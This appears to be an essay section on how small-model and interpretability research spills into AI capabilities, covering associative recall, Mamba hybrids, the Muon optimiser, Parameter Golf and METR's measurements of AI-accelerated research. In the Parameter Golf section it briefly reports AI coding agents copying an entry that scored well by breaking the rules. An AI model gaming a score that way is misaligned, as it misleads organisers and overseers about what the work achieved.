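Hyena's success at recall did not fully transfer to real text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), by a group that included several of the researchers behind H3 and Hyena, compared 17 language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, all trained on the same data. Some used attention and others used designs that need less computation. The models with attention still predicted text better, by up to 2.1 points of perplexity.

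To find the source of the difference, they separated the tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text, leaving out pairs that were common in the training data. These recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap. With models of about 360 million weights, Hyena had a perplexity of 3.83 on recall tokens, compared with 1.98 for attention. On all other tokens the two were nearly equal, at 10.75 and 10.62. A transformer with 70 million weights was better at recall than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

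The earlier toy task required one recall per sequence, always at the end, and usually used fewer than 50 different tokens. Predicting real text may require several recalls at different distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder version, **multi-query associative recall**. For example, after "a 4 b 7 c 2", a model might have to complete "c" with "2", which is one token back, and then "a" with "4", which is seven tokens back.

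Attention handles this easily because it uses the text to select which positions to draw on. A convolution gives each distance a fixed weight whatever the text contains, so it has to keep information from many distances and select from it afterwards. Arora and colleagues proved that the width these designs need for the task grows with sequence length, while the width attention needs does not. They also found that adding an operation that depends on the text, such as attention restricted to repeated pairs, to fewer than a tenth of the layers let the convolutional models outperform the transformer on ordinary text.

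The original task exposed a weakness in state space models, but passing it did not show that a new design was good enough. Someone using a toy task to judge a safety method could also make the mistake of treating a pass as sufficient evidence.

### Recall in commercial models

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, also makes its memory depend on the text, so the model can keep some tokens and ignore others. Dao had worked on both H3 and Hyena, and Mamba's basic unit adapts the one in H3. Gu and Dao, too, tested their model on an induction task.

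Several commercial models now combine descendants of this work with a smaller amount of attention. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, has about nine layers of Mamba-2 for every layer of attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which followed that December, also combine the two. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a related design, Gated DeltaNet, in three of every four layers. The companies chose these designs largely to process long texts more efficiently. These models are not the strongest available, and the companies that make the strongest ones do not publish their designs.

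Interpretability probably deserves only a small part of the credit. Associative recall is much older than mechanistic interpretability. According to Arora and colleagues, machine learning researchers were using it to test networks by 2014, and research on associative memory goes back to 1969. Anthropic contributed a convincing reason to think that this old test measured something important in language models. Fu and colleagues also based much of H3's design on linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires, and much of H3's speed came from a better algorithm for Nvidia's chips.

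*Hungry Hungry Hippos* reports that adding two layers of ordinary attention to an H3 model lowered its perplexity to 19.6, better than the transformer's 20.6. But Gated State Spaces, which had done badly on the recall tasks, reached 19.8 with the same two layers. Commercial models have adopted this mixture of attention and state space layers, but an engineer who tried adding some attention to the older model would have found most of the benefit at that size without H3.

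Even so, Anthropic's work probably made some difference. H3 came out within a year of the 2022 paper on induction heads and used that paper's argument to choose its tasks. Lawrence Chan's claim that no advance inspired by interpretability has contributed to the best models may still be true, but this line of work has contributed to some fairly good ones. A reasonable guess is that it brought efficient designs forward by some months. Anyone studying two-layer attention-only models in 2021 who asked "Who will cite my work?" would probably have thought only of other interpretability researchers.

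### Muon and the race to train GPT-2

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024, and their aim from the start was faster training. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For nearly a decade most developers of language models used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Muon first succeeded in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Jordan founded.

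Contestants in the speedrun train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Each run uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest training time wins. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. At $3.44 an hour per chip, the compute cost of one run fell from about $21 to 66 cents.

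Muon treats each table of weights as a whole. The proposed change to a table is a combination of separate patterns, and a few strong patterns usually drown out the rest. Muon makes their strengths more equal, which probably helps the network learn from rarer patterns. It does so by repeating a short calculation, usually five times, that changes each strength *s* as follows:

*s* ← 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

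Suppose one pattern has a strength of 0.8 and another has 0.1. After five rounds, the strengths are about 1.12 and 0.71, so the first is 1.6 times as strong as the second instead of eight times. The calculation needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Muon also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026).

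A trick that works in a 45-minute run could easily fail in one that lasts for months. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Muon at a much larger scale in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for each table. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They found that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW.

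Other estimates of the saving vary widely. *Muon* (2025) tested the optimiser on newer model designs and found that it needed 48 to 52 per cent less compute than AdamW to reach the same loss. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed only 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens, in models with up to 4 billion weights. Part of the difference may be due to how well each group tuned AdamW. Even the lower estimate would be a large saving for a company training a frontier system.

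Companies adopted Muon quickly. Moonshot AI used a version of it for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, or 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the other large models trained with it. Researchers still use the speedrun as a first test. *NorMuon* (2025), for example, tests a variant of Muon in the speedrun's setting on models with 124 million and 350 million weights, then on models with 1.1 billion and 5.4 billion.

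Muon's advantage may not survive every later stage of training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares how much models learned and forgot during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Muon always gave the lower loss before fine-tuning, but with enough initial training data, the AdamW models did better afterwards. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data. The experiments used at most 38.4 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model uses, and developers may have ways around the problem. But the results show that choosing an optimiser by the speedrun's single measure could be a mistake.

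Most of the other speedrun improvements are less famous but hold up fairly well in somewhat larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, though the gains are slightly larger in the smaller model. Jordan himself does not expect some of the tricks to work at scale. The same post estimates that between 2019 and 2026 the compute needed to train a GPT-2-sized model fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, not counting improvements in the data.

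### Parameter Golf

OpenAI held a similar contest, Parameter Golf, in 2026. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes together, and contestants had ten minutes to train the model on eight H100 chips. The goal was again the lowest loss on unseen web text. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. The cloud company Runpod gave $1 million worth of compute.

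Many of the best entries combined and tuned earlier ideas, including Muon with weight decay. Others used quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. 16 megabytes can hold 16 million weights at 8 bits each, or 32 million at 4 bits. Some contestants let the model keep learning during the test, but only from text it had already been scored on. Others reused the same layers several times or represented capital letters more compactly.

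OpenAI also had a track for unusual ideas. It measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to store each byte of text. The simple baseline scored 1.22, and half of the track's entries beat it. The best scored 1.12, which is 8 per cent lower.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced using any of these techniques in a commercial model. Some tricks that help under a 16-megabyte limit would be pointless in a frontier system. The company still benefited, because one of its aims was to find talented researchers. This supports Oliver Habryka's point that the skills people gain on small models are valuable to AI companies, whatever the experiments find.

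Nearly everyone who entered mentioned using AI coding agents, which can write code, run experiments and respond to the results with little supervision. OpenAI found that agents made it easier to take part and to try speculative ideas. The agents also produced many minor variations on the leading entries. When an entry got a very good score by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied it. On some days hundreds of entries arrived, and OpenAI had to build its own agent to pick out the ones people should check.

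### Why small runs suit capability research

These examples show that using small models does little to prevent spillover. Engineers who want to improve a large model have good reason to start with a small one, because runs that take minutes let them try hundreds of ideas. Alignment researchers who use small models for their speed are using a standard method of capability research.

Whether a small experiment helps commercial AI depends more on the question behind it than on its size. Speedrun contestants look for ways to make the loss fall sooner, so every success is by definition a way to train that model faster. Méloux and colleagues asked how many circuits explain an XOR network, and no answer would make a network train faster. Anthropic's work on induction heads falls between these. The researchers wanted to know how transformers work, but they identified an ability that a good language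 model needs, and other people could build a test for it.

How easily developers can use a result also matters. Adopting Muon means replacing one part of the training program and retuning a few settings, while the model stays the same. Large companies were using it within about a year. H3 and Hyena required new kinds of layers and special software to make them fast. Their descendants took longer to reach commercial models, where they are usually combined with ordinary attention. A company that switched to a sparse language model would have a much worse product.

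### Agents that search over training runs

Some impractical experiments have also relied on tedium as a barrier to commercial use. Few engineers would read through a long list of findings about toy models and test each one for a possible use, but an AI agent can do this work however tedious it is.

The speedrun's official history credits four of the records set between late 2025 and early 2026 to an AI agent working with a person. One of these agents found a bug the human contestants had missed, which had kept one of the program's settings from taking effect for months. None of the four improvements was as original as Muon.

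METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested agents on the same contest in July 2026 to compare them with people on the same budget. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. If an agent finds a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000 and then gets stuck, it is better value than people up to a budget of $2,500 and worse value after that. METR calls this crossover point the **expenditure horizon**.

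The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agents had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about 250,000 dollars for all the human effort on the speedrun. The weakest models found only random variation between runs. In most of the tests, 70 to 90 per cent of the money was spent on compute for experiments, though METR thinks a better setup would waste less.

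These figures are already out of date, because the tests did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence about the effect of AI on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and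 is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear answers, and messier work may have sped up less. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further.

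Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public record contains little about what AI companies use.

Doubling the overall pace requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this with a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

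rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays the same, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Better methods are also only one source of progress, since companies keep increasing training compute. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the overall pace requires discoveries to come two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. All of these figures are very rough.

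### What agents change for impractical experiments

Cheaper labour from agents does little for experiments limited mainly by compute. Even ten times as much compute would let researchers check every circuit in networks with only about three more connections. Agents also do not reduce the compute needed to run sparse models. They help much more with work limited by people's time, as when Gao and colleagues spent a working day on each circuit.

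The greater risk of spillover comes after publication. Until now, an incidental hint in a paper about toy models has helped developers only if someone noticed it and tried it. At the speedrun's record pace, an AI agent could test 1,000 such hints, running each test ten times to allow for random variation, for about $6,600 in compute. Most would fail, and some of the successes would not work in larger models. But a company could afford to do this for every new interpretability paper. Findings about how networks learn, such as those on grokking or random guessing, would give the company more to test than a list of XOR circuits would.

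A more hopeful view is that agents help safety research just as much. They can repeat an experiment with hundreds of seeds, look for a second circuit that contradicts the first, or test an explanation on thousands of unusual inputs. Small-model experiments are among the safety projects agents can do best, because the runs are short and many results have a clear score. Agents could make it practical to check claims that researchers now have to accept based on one network.

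There are two reasons to doubt that the benefits will be equal. The first is that a lower loss is useful to a developer even if nobody understands how an agent achieved it, but the point of most interpretability research is that someone understands the result. ARC ran into this problem when agents wrote many of the entries in its contest and few people explained their methods. The second is that capability researchers may get more compute. In Cotra's simple model, nine times as much labour makes any field three times as productive if its compute stays the same, but six times as productive if it also gets four times as much compute. As labour gets cheaper, progress in safety will depend more on how much compute AI companies and funders set aside for it.
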